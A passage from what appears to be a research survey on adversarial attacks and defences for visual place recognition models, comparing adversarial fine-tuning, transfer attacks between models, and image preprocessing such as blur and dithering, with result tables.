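| SPED | 92.6 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 47.5 | 23.6 |
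| Nordland | 90.7 | 0.0 | 71.9 | 27.6 | 4.9 |

The training lowers clean accuracy by only 2.4 points on Pitts30k but by about 24 on SPED and 19 on Nordland, which include large changes of season or lighting. The most robust version of adversarial training without the anchor did better at ε = 4 but lowered BoQ's average clean score to 63.4, compared with 74.3 for ARAFT.

Retraining helped only when it updated the whole backbone. In short trials on SuperVLAD, the average rank-1 under attack was 35.4 with none of DINOv2's blocks frozen, but at most 0.15 with four or eight frozen. A developer who keeps the public backbone and retrains only the layers above it is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness.

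All of these attacks are white-box. Kira and colleagues report that ARAFT "transfers" to BoQ, meaning that the training settings they chose for SuperVLAD also work for BoQ. They ran no transfer attacks on the hardened models. Since SuperVLAD and BoQ both use the ViT-B version of DINOv2, submitting one model's perturbed queries to the other would be a direct and easy test of how much a shared backbone matters for transfer.

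### A transfer test between place recognition models

In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) perturbed queries using the fast gradient sign method on MixVPR, then submitted them to three other models. Their loss was based on right and wrong locations instead of classes. The queries are 3,876 photographs from a drive through Oxford on an overcast day, and the gallery comes from the same route in sunshine. A result counts as correct if it is within 3 metres of the query's location.

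| Model | Type of test | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, attacked | Drop rate | Mean error, clean | Mean error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | White-box | 86.2 | 24.5 | 72% | 2.86 m | 353.5 m |
| NetVLAD | Transfer | 68.0 | 45.6 | 33% | 103.6 m | 338.6 m |
| SALAD | Transfer | 84.8 | 67.9 | 20% | 1.80 m | 2.43 m |
| AP-GeM | Transfer | 71.1 | 60.2 | 15% | 50.8 m | 118.0 m |

SALAD, the only model with a DINOv2 backbone, loses 17 points of rank-1, but its mean error grows by 63 centimetres, while NetVLAD's more than triples. Most of SALAD's wrong matches seem to be photographs taken a few metres too far along the road. Judged by rank-1 alone, SALAD would seem more affected than AP-GeM, but a robot could still use SALAD to find its approximate position.

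This test provides little evidence about shared backbones, because MixVPR has a convolutional backbone and SALAD does not. The test also uses a single gradient step. An attack made on DINOv2 with a method like SIA might transfer to SALAD much better.

Malone and colleagues also tested attacks that edit the query's embedding directly. Replacing some of its values with random numbers did little harm, while copying values from a random gallery image often produced large errors. Kira and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that transferred attacks do less damage than these feature-space attacks. That is plausible, but the two experiments use different datasets, so their location errors aren't directly comparable. Malone and colleagues instead compare the three transfer victims with MixVPR. Editing an embedding also requires access to the system's internals and leaves the photograph unchanged,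 so it isn't a transfer attack.

The same caution applies to Li and Shang's "generalization" test on eleven place recognition models. On their hardest test set, rank-1 fell from 75.0 to 66.7 for SALAD and from 35.1 to 22.8 for NetVLAD. But they inserted the perturbation between each model's backbone and its summary layer, so these results don't show what happens when someone submits a perturbed photograph to an unknown model.

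### Changing the query before the model sees it

White-box perturbations can be fragile. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues altered perturbed images before passing them to DINOv2. Their main method, Floyd–Steinberg dithering, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the neighbours become darker to compensate. An area's average brightness stays about the same, but the fine pattern of the perturbation changes.

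The attacks minimise cosine similarity to the clean embedding, with ε = 3, which gives roughly 40 dB. The table shows mAP for ViT-S on revisited Oxford under the Easy protocol.

| Change to the image | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Left-right flip | 85.5 | 82.0 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 84.6 | 82.7 | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 82.1 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 75.1 |
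| Dithering, 4 levels | 83.4 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Dithering, 10 levels, then blur | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 75.9 |

Flipping the image undoes almost all the damage from PGD, the basic attack. SIA, which includes flips in its optimisation, still works after flipping but not after blurring. Adding dithering to blur gains less than a point on this model. Dithering is more useful on ViT-L, where three-level dithering without blur gives an mAP of 88.9 under SIA, the same as the undefended model's clean score.

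These are white-box attacks on the backbone, but the attacker doesn't know about the added dithering. Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about it, dithers the image during some optimisation steps, and computes the gradient as if dithering had changed nothing. Under the strongest version of SIA, mAP fell from 71.2 to 64.0 for four-level dithering and from 75.9 to 72.6 for ten-level dithering with blur.

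As they describe it, however, this attacker imitates only the dithering. Blur has an exact gradient, so an attacker could easily include it, and the scores with blur would probably fall further. Perturbations trained for transfer may also be harder to remove. In Bian and colleagues' re-ID tests, JPEG compression undid little of MTGA's damage, although those tests used a larger budget (ε = 8).
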